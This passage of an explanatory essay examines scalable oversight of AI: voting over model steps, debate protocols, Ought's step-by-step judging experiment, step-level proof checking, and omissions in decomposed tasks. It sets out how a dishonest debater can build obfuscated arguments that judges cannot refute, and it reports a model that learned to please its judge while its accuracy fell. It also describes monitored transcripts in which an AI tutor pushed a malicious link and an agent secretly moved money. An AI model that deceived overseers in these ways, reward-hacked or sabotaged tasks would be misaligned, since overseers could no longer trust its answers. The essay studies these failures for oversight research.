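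Meyerson and colleagues made every move a separate task. Each call to the model contained the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the position it led to. For each move the system collected answers until one of them was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

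1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model errs once in a thousand moves. With *k* = 1, the system takes the first answer, and a perfect run of a million moves is practically impossible. With *k* = 2 the chance of a perfect run is about 35%, and with *k* = 3 it is about 99.9%. A lead of three is much stricter than a majority of three checkers, because a two-to-one split isn't enough and the system has to ask again. It requires few additional answers, since the first three nearly always agree. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-mini.

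Shared mistakes were also a problem. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when the system accepted rambling or badly formatted answers and tried to repair them. Discarding such answers removed some of these cases, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. Voting can also make an error more likely. If the model has only a 40% chance of getting a move right and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers that chance to about 23%.

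This method did not require anyone to understand the solution. The researchers supplied the strategy, each call to the model dealt with one move, and the vote only checked whether answers matched. Meyerson and colleagues separate insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out, and they tested execution.

The puzzle has a short explanation. To move 20 disks, you move the top 19 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, then move the 19 on top of it. This also explains the number of moves, since 2 × 524,287 + 1 = 1,048,575. But none of the million moves contains this explanation. A well-known strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Someone could check every move against that rule, correctly approve them all, and still be surprised when the tower ended up on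 the third peg. Premise 1 would be true of that person, but they would not know why the procedure works.

For some tasks, engineers can get the error rate low enough to satisfy premise 1. Formal proofs that a computer checks in Lean are another case. Both depend on each step having a definite right answer and on mistakes being accidental.

### Obfuscated arguments

Someone who wants others to accept a false conclusion can choose the steps so that the mistake is hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) reported that this had happened in debates between people. Debaters argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems before judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and at least one easy physics question wrongly. Each debater supported an answer with several claims. The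 debate then moved to one of those claims and the claims supporting it, and continued this way until it reached something the judge could decide.

Dishonest debaters found various tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the organisers let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement. No rule change stopped the trick that Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which nearly every step was true and neither side knew which was false.

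Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The debaters have to say whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a standard test, which quickly shows that the number isn't prime without revealing the factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

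1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. So it has none.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell which claim was false could keep narrowing the range until they found a prime factor, and neither debater can do that computation. If the honest debater picks a claim at random, the dishonest one splits that range in two again. Ten rounds of splitting would give 1,024 ranges, of which at most two contain a prime factor, so almost any range the judge checks will contain none, as the dishonest debater claims. The dishonest debater can also make the same objection to the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake somewhere.

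Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would make a real debate fail. A judge can see that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is good evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor is very little evidence that none exists. They also gave a version in pure logic, where the judge has no such clue. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the conditional is false. If A is false, the conditional counts as true in logic, and the false assertion is A. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, but a person who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

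The debater can defend each assertion in the same way. To support A, the debater picks a new statement B with even odds of being true and asserts "if B, then A" and "if that conditional holds, then A". Again, if A is false, exactly one of the two new assertions is false. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 assertions is false, so an assertion picked at random is true 99.9% of the time. With accidental errors at that rate, the doctor's plan had a 96% chance of being flawless, but the debater's conclusion is certainly false.

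In the physics debates, the dishonest debater did this in ordinary language. They looked for claims that an honest debater might make, that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that had about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. After several rounds, they had a set of substantial claims, some of them false, that they could use to support the wrong answer. The honest arguments didn't look much better. Two that Barnes and Christiano drew up had around 30 claims each and were less than half filled in. Often the judge would have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

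An expert can know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to point to the bad step, because her knowledge may be organized differently from the argument. Suppose a doctor has seen dozens of patients like the one with ten medicines get worse on similar plans, so she has excellent reason to reject this one. If someone defends it with 400 claims about enzymes and blood levels, her experience may not help her assess any single claim, and the most she can honestly tell a judge is that each has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write a step-by-step argument that would make a layperson equally confident.

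One remedy is to make both sides write out everything in advance so that the judge or a trained model can check it. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version people can check may be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own computation is short. Amplification has the same problem. In a comment on the 2020 report, Barnes explained that a tree of subquestions may include some the model can't answer, and that an observer can't always tell such a tree from a good one without expanding all of it.

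It is uncertain how often obfuscated arguments would arise in practice. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the physics arguments, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically. In 2025 she thought it plausible that her recipe doesn't work for every false claim, and that the honest debaters could have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But even one such argument can lead a judge to endorse a false conclusion, because the judge can examine any number of steps, judge nearly all of them correctly, and never learn that premise 1 is false.

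### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes debate rules under which the honest side no longer has to find the bad step. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states a probability for it.
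2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with it.
5. In the last round a person judges the remaining claim.

Alice first receives a small payment, which is larger the more Bob believes her answer. After that, she gains when Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses when they conflict in the other direction. Bob gains whatever Alice loses. The stakes rise every round, so if Bob is exposed late, he loses more than he could have won by lying earlier.

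Suppose Alice defends a false answer with four subclaims, one of them false, and neither system can tell which. Bob can say that each is 75% likely to be true, that exactly one is false, and that Alice's answer is therefore wrong. Like Makinson's author, he has confidence in each statement but none in the conjunction, and he can say so under the rules without contradicting himself. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only a quarter. If she again hides one falsehood among four, he is off by at most a sixteenth. Alice can't exploit his errors because she can't predict where they are.

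A dishonest Bob could abuse the same freedom to reject a true answer. Given a sound argument in 41 steps, he could say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. He would then give each step only a 2.4% chance of being wrong, yet deny the conclusion outright. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need to assume that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means that small doubts about the subclaims can cast less doubt on the conclusion.

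The paper's example is a drug that two-thirds of the published studies find effective. If 200 of 300 studies are favourable, a critic would have to overturn about 50 of those 200, a quarter, to remove the majority. Here ρ is 4, however many studies there are. The treatment plan, by contrast, needs all ten medicines to be acceptable, so a 10% doubt about each is enough to reject it completely. Its ρ is 10, the highest value possible with ten subclaims.

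With this assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice who has a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims earns at least a certain fixed amount on average, whatever Bob does. They also prove that against a dishonest Alice, Bob always has a strategy, needing not much more computation than hers, that limits her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth. Only the guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. Bob can defeat an unstable argument whether or not it is true, so the protocol rejects some true answers in order to reject false ones.

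The result concerns averages over many questions and doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on any particular one. Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few. The proof that a good strategy for Bob exists relies on a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the right answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the co-authors found and corrected the error, and a revised text appeared in July 2026.

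Stability may be hard to achieve. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plainer account of the first version, Barnes praised the theory but said it didn't solve her original examples. She pointed out that the stability assumption excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Under the corrected definition, such an argument can still count as stable with a high ρ, but this brings no benefit. For the ten medicines, training would need roughly as many debates to expose a flaw as if Bob challenged subclaims at random.

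Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for the lowest-level claims, because a majority vote over the evidence then outweighs individual errors. They leave open whether a judge can tell that evidence is independent. An unreviewed note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, explains that all the evidence may rest on one hidden mistake, as with the three checkers and their handbook. Each piece can then look as reliable as it should, and adding more does not correct the mistake.

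Researchers have only begun to test these ideas. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts, and found that the two settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies instead of truthful ones. They blame a mismatch between the theory and how training works, and argue that small scale isn't the only cause. But both systems started from a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. The result is therefore weak evidence about stronger models. Google DeepMind's alignment team had more success with an ordinary debate between two models on mathematics problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that a model trained alone on a judge's approval soon learned to please the judge while its real accuracy fell, and that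 debate could reduce this.

### What the judge knows at the end

If prover-estimator debate works, it gives people good grounds to rely on the answers of a system trained with it, but not an understanding of those answers, and its designers don't claim that it does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A second system objects to one function, the first defends it by tracing what the function does, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library is in use. The human judge can look that up and give a correct verdict for training, having understood one narrow claim and perhaps nothing else about the program.

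In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the hope was that whenever people rely on an answer, the process ends with a human who fully understood why it is correct. Carro and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence on whether ordinary debate achieves this. Reading a debate raised individual human judges' accuracy on the disputed question from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, this group had only about 90 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a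 modest benefit. It gives no firm evidence that the judges had learned something they could apply to a related question, which is one test of understanding.

When Bob defeats an obfuscated argument, people learn even less about the reasons. He wins by being suitably unsure about every step, without anyone having to find the false one. A hospital that used such a system to assess treatment plans might have excellent grounds for rejecting one, but if the patient's daughter asked what was wrong with it, the doctor could only tell her that it probably contained a mistake somewhere.

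## Experiments in which people judge one step of an argument

In January 2020, Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument about a film review. The judges saw neither the other steps nor the review, whereas the judge in an ordinary debate usually reads the whole exchange before naming a winner. The experiment bears directly on premise 1 because it measured how well people judge steps when they know almost nothing about the whole.

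### An argument about a film review, cut into steps

For each trial, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. An expert, who worked for Ought and had read the entire review, made a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if they thought it was false.

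The case was a tree, with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and short quotations from the review supporting each subclaim. A second expert who had also read the review added rebuttals, which could contain only further quotations from the review. A rebuttal might show, for instance, that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given both. Each judge gave a probability from 0% to 100% and a short explanation. Those judging the main claim read at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, while a review could run to about 5,000 characters.

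At least four people judged each step. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed, and the hospital's verdict depends on its ten medicines in the same way.

### What 2,722 judgements added up to

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. In the version with two levels of support, the trees contained 207 steps, a little over four per tree, which received 1,552 judgements. Another 344 judgements were of a shallower version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly. In the remaining 826 judgements, people saw only the claim. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false" they got 20 of 51 claims right. People could not guess the answers from the claims alone, so any success with the trees had to come from the arguments.

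Ought needed two settings to turn several judgements of a step into a pass or a fail. One fixed which judgement counted, such as the median or the lowest, and the other fixed how high that judgement had to be. Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, picking the pair that passed the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of passed claims that are true, above 80%.

With the best settings for the two-level trees, 10 true claims passed and 14 failed, while 1 false claim passed and 24 failed. Precision was therefore 10 out of 11, or 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims that passed, was only 0.42. The procedure classified 34 of the 49 claims correctly, an accuracy of 0.69. Someone who answered "false" every time would have scored 0.51. Other settings gave much weaker results:

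| Judgement that counts for each step | It must exceed | True claims passed (of 24) | False claims passed (of 25) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Almost the lowest (1st percentile) | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| None: always answer "false" | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0.51 |

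Ought searched the whole range of settings, and few combinations gave both high precision and high accuracy, so the first row's result is less impressive than it would be if its settings had been fixed in advance. A procedure that passed 11 claims without regard to their truth would pick 10 or more true ones less than once in 500 attempts, but that figure doesn't account for the search. The third row's settings look more like ones a person might have chosen beforehand, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. The judgements probably carried some information about which claims were true, but how much is very uncertain.

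The best settings also amount to a veto. Each tree received about 32 judgements on average, and one answer below 23% was usually enough to reject the claim, so a single sceptic could stop it. A majority vote would have done worse because the judges tended to believe what they read. Their average answer was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had made up a false claim.

The veto makes true claims more likely to fail as the number of judgements grows, because each judgement adds a chance of an unreasonably low answer, just as each of the doctor's 41 judgements adds a chance of a mistake. This may partly explain why 14 of the 24 true claims failed. With ten times as many steps, almost every true claim would fail, so Ought would have to find new settings for every size of tree.

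The experiment provides little evidence on whether further decomposition helps, which is the question that matters most for factored cognition. With separately chosen settings, the shallower trees reached an accuracy of 0.65, and Ought did not find a clear difference between that and the deeper trees' 0.69. Judges at the top of the deeper trees also had somewhat more text to read, which could account for a small advantage.

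All these figures measure whether the procedure classified claims correctly. Ought did not test whether any judge understood the review, and the design gave judges little chance to understand it. The people who judged the top step had to assume the subclaims were true, and the people who had evidence for a subclaim did not see how it fit into the argument. A formula then produced the verdict. Ought tried to keep people from judging several steps of the same tree and discarded judgements from those who reported knowing too much.

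Only the two experts saw the whole review. They chose the claim, the evidence and the objections, so Ought had divided up the judging but not the work of finding out what mattered in it.

### "Kids" and "brats"

Ought reviewed each mistake made under the settings in the third row of the table. It listed nine false claims that had passed and twelve true claims that had failed, although its accuracy figure implies that only eight false claims passed.

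One of the false claims, in simplified form, was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who reads only these lines may well picture teenagers. Other remarks in the review, including one that a member of the group is a college graduate, make it clear that the reviewer was insulting immature people in their twenties.

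Ought described the general condition with probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation alone makes the claim more likely than not, but the full text cancels that support. A judge who answers 60% has correctly answered the question "how likely is this, given these quotations?" Premise 1 can therefore be true of every judge in such a case, even though Premise 2 is false because the step omits something relevant to the claim.

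The second expert was supposed to supply what was missing, but often could not fit it into 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough. In other cases the relevant remarks were scattered through the review.

Scattered evidence is hard to use because quoting only some of it moves a judge only part of the way. To take a reasonable judge from 60% to 10% confidence that the characters are at school, the odds must go from 3 to 2 in favour to 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review must be 13.5 times as likely if the characters are adults. If four separate remarks contribute equally and independently, each is only about 1.9 times as likely if the characters are adults (the fourth root of 13.5). A rebuttal that quotes one remark then brings the judge down to 44%, one with room for two brings them down to 29%, and reaching 10% takes all four.

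Researchers who check the output of language models have met the same problem. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) tests whether the documents given to a model support the claims in its answer. The method first compares each claim with separate chunks of the documents. At this stage a claim can be "locally entailed, globally overridden", as happened with the brats. A second check therefore rereads all the documents and treats the first results only as hints about where to look. A person can easily reread a film review, but someone who reread a library of books, or the million workspaces of a large amplification tree, would no longer be working under a context limit.

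### The film banned in China

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Four subclaims supported it, again in simplified form:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
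4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The four subclaims leave out what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. Together they seem to cover the claim because the first three are about politics and the fourth is about excitement.

The judges could have rejected this step without knowing anything else about the review, because comparing the claim with the four subclaims shows that the claim could be false even if all four subclaims were true. They passed it anyway, so premise 1 failed at the point where the subclaims had to be combined. A similar oversight contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed. Ought also blamed overly complex steps in eight of the nine, since a judge often had to weigh the exact wording of a claim against several pieces of evidence and a rebuttal.

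The second expert could not point out the gap, because a rebuttal had to consist of quotations, and a reviewer who never felt glad about the political statement has no reason to say so.

### Which failures a larger tree might cure

Ought proposed several remedies but had not tried them. Rebuttals could be claims with their own supporting quotations and rebuttals. Experts could break complex steps into simpler ones, which makes trees larger. Judges could get more practice and feedback, and several people could vet each claim and tree before judging began.

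Larger trees should help when evidence is scattered. A rebuttal could claim that the activists are adults and put each of the four remarks in its own node below that claim, so that no judge has to fit all four into 200 characters. The second expert still has to know that the remarks exist, and in Ought's experiment the expert knew because they had read the whole review.

Larger trees might also make some of the failed true claims convincing. In six of the twelve that failed, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a convincing small tree. Ought quotes a paragraph about a film whose heroine, Ruth, has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, sits in traffic behind a truck spewing smoke, and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a man in a bar. No single sentence reveals much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole is favourable. Ought expected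 larger trees to handle such cases, which may be too optimistic. An expert could make a subclaim out of each scene, but if the praise comes from how the reviewer describes the three together, a judge who reads only about the truck won't see anything favourable.

Making the argument tree larger does little by itself to help judges notice the gap in the argument about the film banned in China. An expert could split the top step into "the reviewer was glad that the film was spreading" and "what pleased the reviewer was the spread of its political statement", and judges would then probably ask for evidence of the second. But the expert would split the step there only by luck or after noticing the gap. A larger tree also has more places where subclaims have to combine, and judges can miss the same kind of gap in any of them.

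Letting the second expert explain the flaw looks more promising. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the same language model on two ways of judging research-level mathematics. The model scored 0.68 when judging whether a whole solution was valid and 0.90 when judging whether one stated error invalidated the solution, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This supports Ought's idea that a judge can assess an objection more easily than find one. Unlike Ought's judges, however, the model could read the full solution while it assessed the objection. Someone or something also had to propose the error first.

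Some failures had little to do with the size of the trees. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the evidence contributed to eight of the twelve rejections of true claims, and a larger tree would give them more chances to make mistakes. Ought also concluded that three of the false claims that passed were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the rejected claims was unclear. An expert's opinion was the only standard of truth. If experts are right nine times out of ten when they are 90% sure, about five of the 49 labels would be wrong, so part of the procedure's measured error may come from the experts' mistakes.

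Ought hoped eventually to use five-level trees and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. The 2020 results are weak evidence of how well that would work, because the experts chose claims that suited two-level trees and stayed close to the text of a single review. The experts were also Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment.

### Checking the steps of mathematical solutions

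Recent studies in mathematics show more clearly how reliably people and models judge steps, because a mathematical step is usually right or wrong, while readers can reasonably disagree about what a film reviewer meant. However, the judges in these studies could usually see the entire solution.

People make mistakes even when the steps are easy to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 American university students checked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, nine with a planted error and one correct. Students who read the solutions as ordinary text found the step containing the error 66.1% of the time. They correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong 73.5% of the time, though calling all ten wrong would have scored 90%.

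Other students saw the same reasoning as a diagram, with arrows from each quantity to the results that depended on it, and identified the wrong step 85.2% of the time. The arrows can't explain the whole improvement, because the diagram also had colour coding, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps, and students who had those aids with ordinary sentences reached 79.3%. Although the task was to judge individual steps, students did it much better when the layout helped them keep track of the rest of the solution.

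Experts take a long time to judge harder steps. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that AI models had written to competition problems, many at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, the doctor's 41 judgements would take her about 11 hours.

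Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's success rates on correct and incorrect steps, so a checker that passes everything scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best at 86.5%, but reached only 70.6% when it had to name the first mistake in a solution. Weaker models passed nearly every step, much as Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. Majority voting over up to 16 quick answers barely improved the one model they tried it on, while giving that model more time to reason helped considerably. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the leniency of weak checkers matters wherever a less capable judge supervises a more capable system.

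In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) came closer to Ought's conditions. They asked a model to judge the same 1,860 steps one at a time, either with the whole solution or with only the problem and the step. Without the rest of the solution, the model missed more real errors and a larger share of its objections were mistaken, however many times they repeated the check. The labels explain part of this difference, because they count a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, which the model can't detect from the step alone.

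A piece of a proof can be easier to check in isolation if it comes with the right context. Barkallah and colleagues had a model rewrite each proof as self-contained modules with stated premises and conclusions, and then checked the modules separately. They tested this method on 16 research-level proofs in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. One run caught 66% of the errors, while a model that read the original proof all at once caught 54%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The difference is roughly three errors, but the method also did better on two larger collections.

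One error it caught was the kind of slip that Poincaré described. A solution proved that a set never contains both a number and its negative, but later used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} fits the first statement but not the second. The checker noticed the change when the earlier result was written out next to the later argument. But the model that wrote out the premises, like Ought's experts, had read the whole proof.

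A proof may not contain everything a checker needs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, had a model expand every step in detail and record which facts came from the proof and which came from elsewhere. This method rejected all 10 invalid proofs in a set of 21, while checking each proof as a whole caught 8. It also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a group being linear, which roughly means that matrices can represent its elements. Specialists in that field assume this without writing it down. The model lacked this background knowledge and could not find the assumption in the text.

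## What bears on a decision but appears in no step

A doctor who made none of the mistakes that Ought's judges made could still approve a dangerous plan. Suppose she makes all 41 judgements about the ten medicines correctly, by the standard that each one sets. But the third medicine blocks a liver enzyme that clears the sixth, the blood thinner, from the patient's body. When someone takes a medicine regularly, its average level in the blood settles at

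average level = rate of intake ÷ clearance

If the third medicine halves the clearance, the blood thinner builds up to twice the intended level, and the patient may bleed. No step covers this interaction, so premise 2, that the steps and joining rules contain everything that bears on the decision, is false.

One reply is that the doctor did make a mistake, because the right dose of a blood thinner depends on what else the patient takes. The hospital can define the dose check that way, but whoever checks the sixth dose then has to know about the other nine medicines, so the step is no longer self-contained. Steps wide enough to catch interactions require contributors to see much of the whole task. This is easy with ten medicines, whose names fit on a slip of paper, but harder with larger tasks.

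### Counting the interactions

A task with *n* parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more.

| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |
| 41 | 820 | 10,660 | about 2.2 trillion |
| 400 | 79,800 | about 10.6 million | about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ |

At a minute each, the doctor can check the 45 extra pairs in 45 minutes, and a computer can compare the ten names with a table of known interactions almost at once. But adding steps to make premise 2 true makes premise 1 harder to satisfy. If she checks the pairs herself, she makes 86 judgements in total, and at 99% reliability for each, her chance of making no mistake drops from 66% to 42%.

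Going through all 1,013 combinations would take her about 17 hours, and she would have little evidence to judge them by, because researchers have never tested most combinations of five or six medicines. The million or so workspaces in Ought's three rounds of amplification form about 510 billion pairs. Checking just the pairs, at a minute each, would take more than four million years of full-time work.

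A group of medicines can also be unsafe even when every pair in it is safe. Suppose the patient's blood pressure can safely fall by 25 points, and three of his medicines each lower it by 10. Any two of them lower it by 20, so all 45 pairs pass, but the three together lower it by 30 and he may faint.

Someone who notices that three medicines use up the same safety margin does not have to check 120 groups of three. They can add one step that sums the expected falls in blood pressure and compares the total with 25. This step covers groups of every size, and anybody could check it. The table therefore shows how much checking is needed when nobody knows what to look for. But the three medicines may treat heart failure, an enlarged prostate and depression, and a person who checks only one of them has no reason to compare it with the others. Somebody has to look at the whole plan to know which check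 to add.

A factored task can include a step that checks for interactions. Ought's rules allow one worker to receive the list of ten names and say which medicines might affect one another. This works well when a short description of each part is enough to reveal the interaction, as it is for medicines that pharmacologists have studied together. It fails when the interaction depends on a detail that the list leaves out, such as the patient taking the third medicine only on bad days.

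### Four kinds of omission

Besides interactions between steps, other problems can make a decision go wrong without appearing in any step. Nobody may have asked a relevant question, a fact may have been lost between one level of the task and the next, or a step may have served a goal that made sense for that step but not for the whole decision.

All four appear in a single office task. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses this task to explain how AI agents, meaning language models that work through tasks by operating software, lose track of what they are doing. The agent has to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. It splits this into steps such as finding the contracts, collecting usage figures for each tool and making the prices comparable.

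The agent recommends cancelling a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses, which closes the gap in the budget. But another tool, which the company is keeping, relies on the cheap one to exchange data. Someone who looked at either tool alone would see no reason for concern, because the problem is in how the two interact, as with the liver enzyme.

Nobody asks where the list of subscriptions comes from. The agent builds it from the finance department's workbook, and every row is correct. But some employees pay for subscriptions with their own cards, and those never reach the workbook. Checking the list row by row would not reveal the problem, because the missing subscriptions have no rows. Similarly, the patient might take a herbal remedy that he buys himself and has never mentioned. This kind of omission is harder to plan for than interactions between known parts, because there is no formula for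 the number of questions that nobody asked.

The agent can find a relevant fact and then fail to pass it on. For example, it may notice that most of the activity in one tool comes from service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people, but carry only the human logins into the comparison, so that a heavily used tool looks idle. A pharmacist would make the same mistake by approving a dose on condition that the patient has a weekly blood test, then reporting only "acceptable". Such losses add up in deeply nested tasks. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one office task that an agent had completed successfully, and found 53 goals nested up to ten levels deep. If a relevant fact has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it has a 63% chance of surviving all nine handovers from the bottom level to the top.

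Converting every contract to a monthly price makes sense only as a local goal. It makes the contracts easier to compare, but it hides that one annual contract renews itself next week, which is the deadline the whole task is about. In the treatment plan, each medicine might improve a measurement such as blood pressure or cholesterol, while the patient mainly wants to stay steady enough on his feet to live at home. Someone did ask whether each medicine would improve a measurement, but that was a poor substitute for asking whether the plan would keep him steady enough to do so.

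The boundaries are blurry, since a good enough question about what the company's tools depend on would also have revealed the interaction. They are still useful because the remedies differ. An extra pairwise check won't find subscriptions that are missing from the list, and the doctor won't learn what the patient wants from a fuller report by the pharmacist.

Ritchie and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations and do not say how often each occurs. They trained a language model on 363 office tasks, and it then kept better track of goals and facts in both office work and programming. Its success rate on a set of programming problems rose by 5.8 percentage points, although it had not trained on any programming tasks. Omissions therefore depend partly on skill. But the agent in the subscription example can still lose sight of the whole, even though it does all the work itself and no context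 limit prevents it from seeing the rest of the task.

### When splitting the task removes the question

Splitting a question into subtasks can lose the original question. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports experiments in which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, split each question into subtasks, proposed an answer to each, and rated its confidence from 0 to 1. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and they could also correct the others. The model then combined all the answers into a final one. The researchers collected answers from 59 people and tested the method on 122 questions on which the model's confidence had been especially low. Questions had about nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer about one in five of them.

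Seventeen of the 122 questions asked whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split it into ten subtasks about gardening, such as how to remove weeds and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself with high confidence. No subtask in either case addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

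| Source of the transcripts | Questions | People without help | Model alone | Split into subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor with a hidden aim | 7 | 4 right | 6 right | 0 right |
| Agent that may be sabotaging a task | 6 | 1 right | 5 right | 0 right |
| Assistant that may be lying about facts | 4 | 4 right | 3 right | 0 right |
| Total | 17 | 9 right | 14 right | 0 right |

Tossing a coin would have got eight or nine of the yes-or-no questions right. A score of zero suggests that many of the combined answers contained no verdict on the assistant. The participants had the original question on their screens, but the interface prompted them only about the subtasks. A participant who endorsed ten correct answers about gardening would have judged every step correctly but learned nothing about the link.

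Splitting raised the number of correct answers from 9 to 11 out of 20 on some other questions, which required looking up several facts and connecting them. On graduate-level science questions the number fell from 6 to 1 out of 12, and accuracy across all 122 questions fell from 35.2% to 29.5%. In some logic puzzles the model translated each character's statement into formal logic with full confidence, but no subtask was to solve the puzzle itself, so that was left until the model combined the answers.

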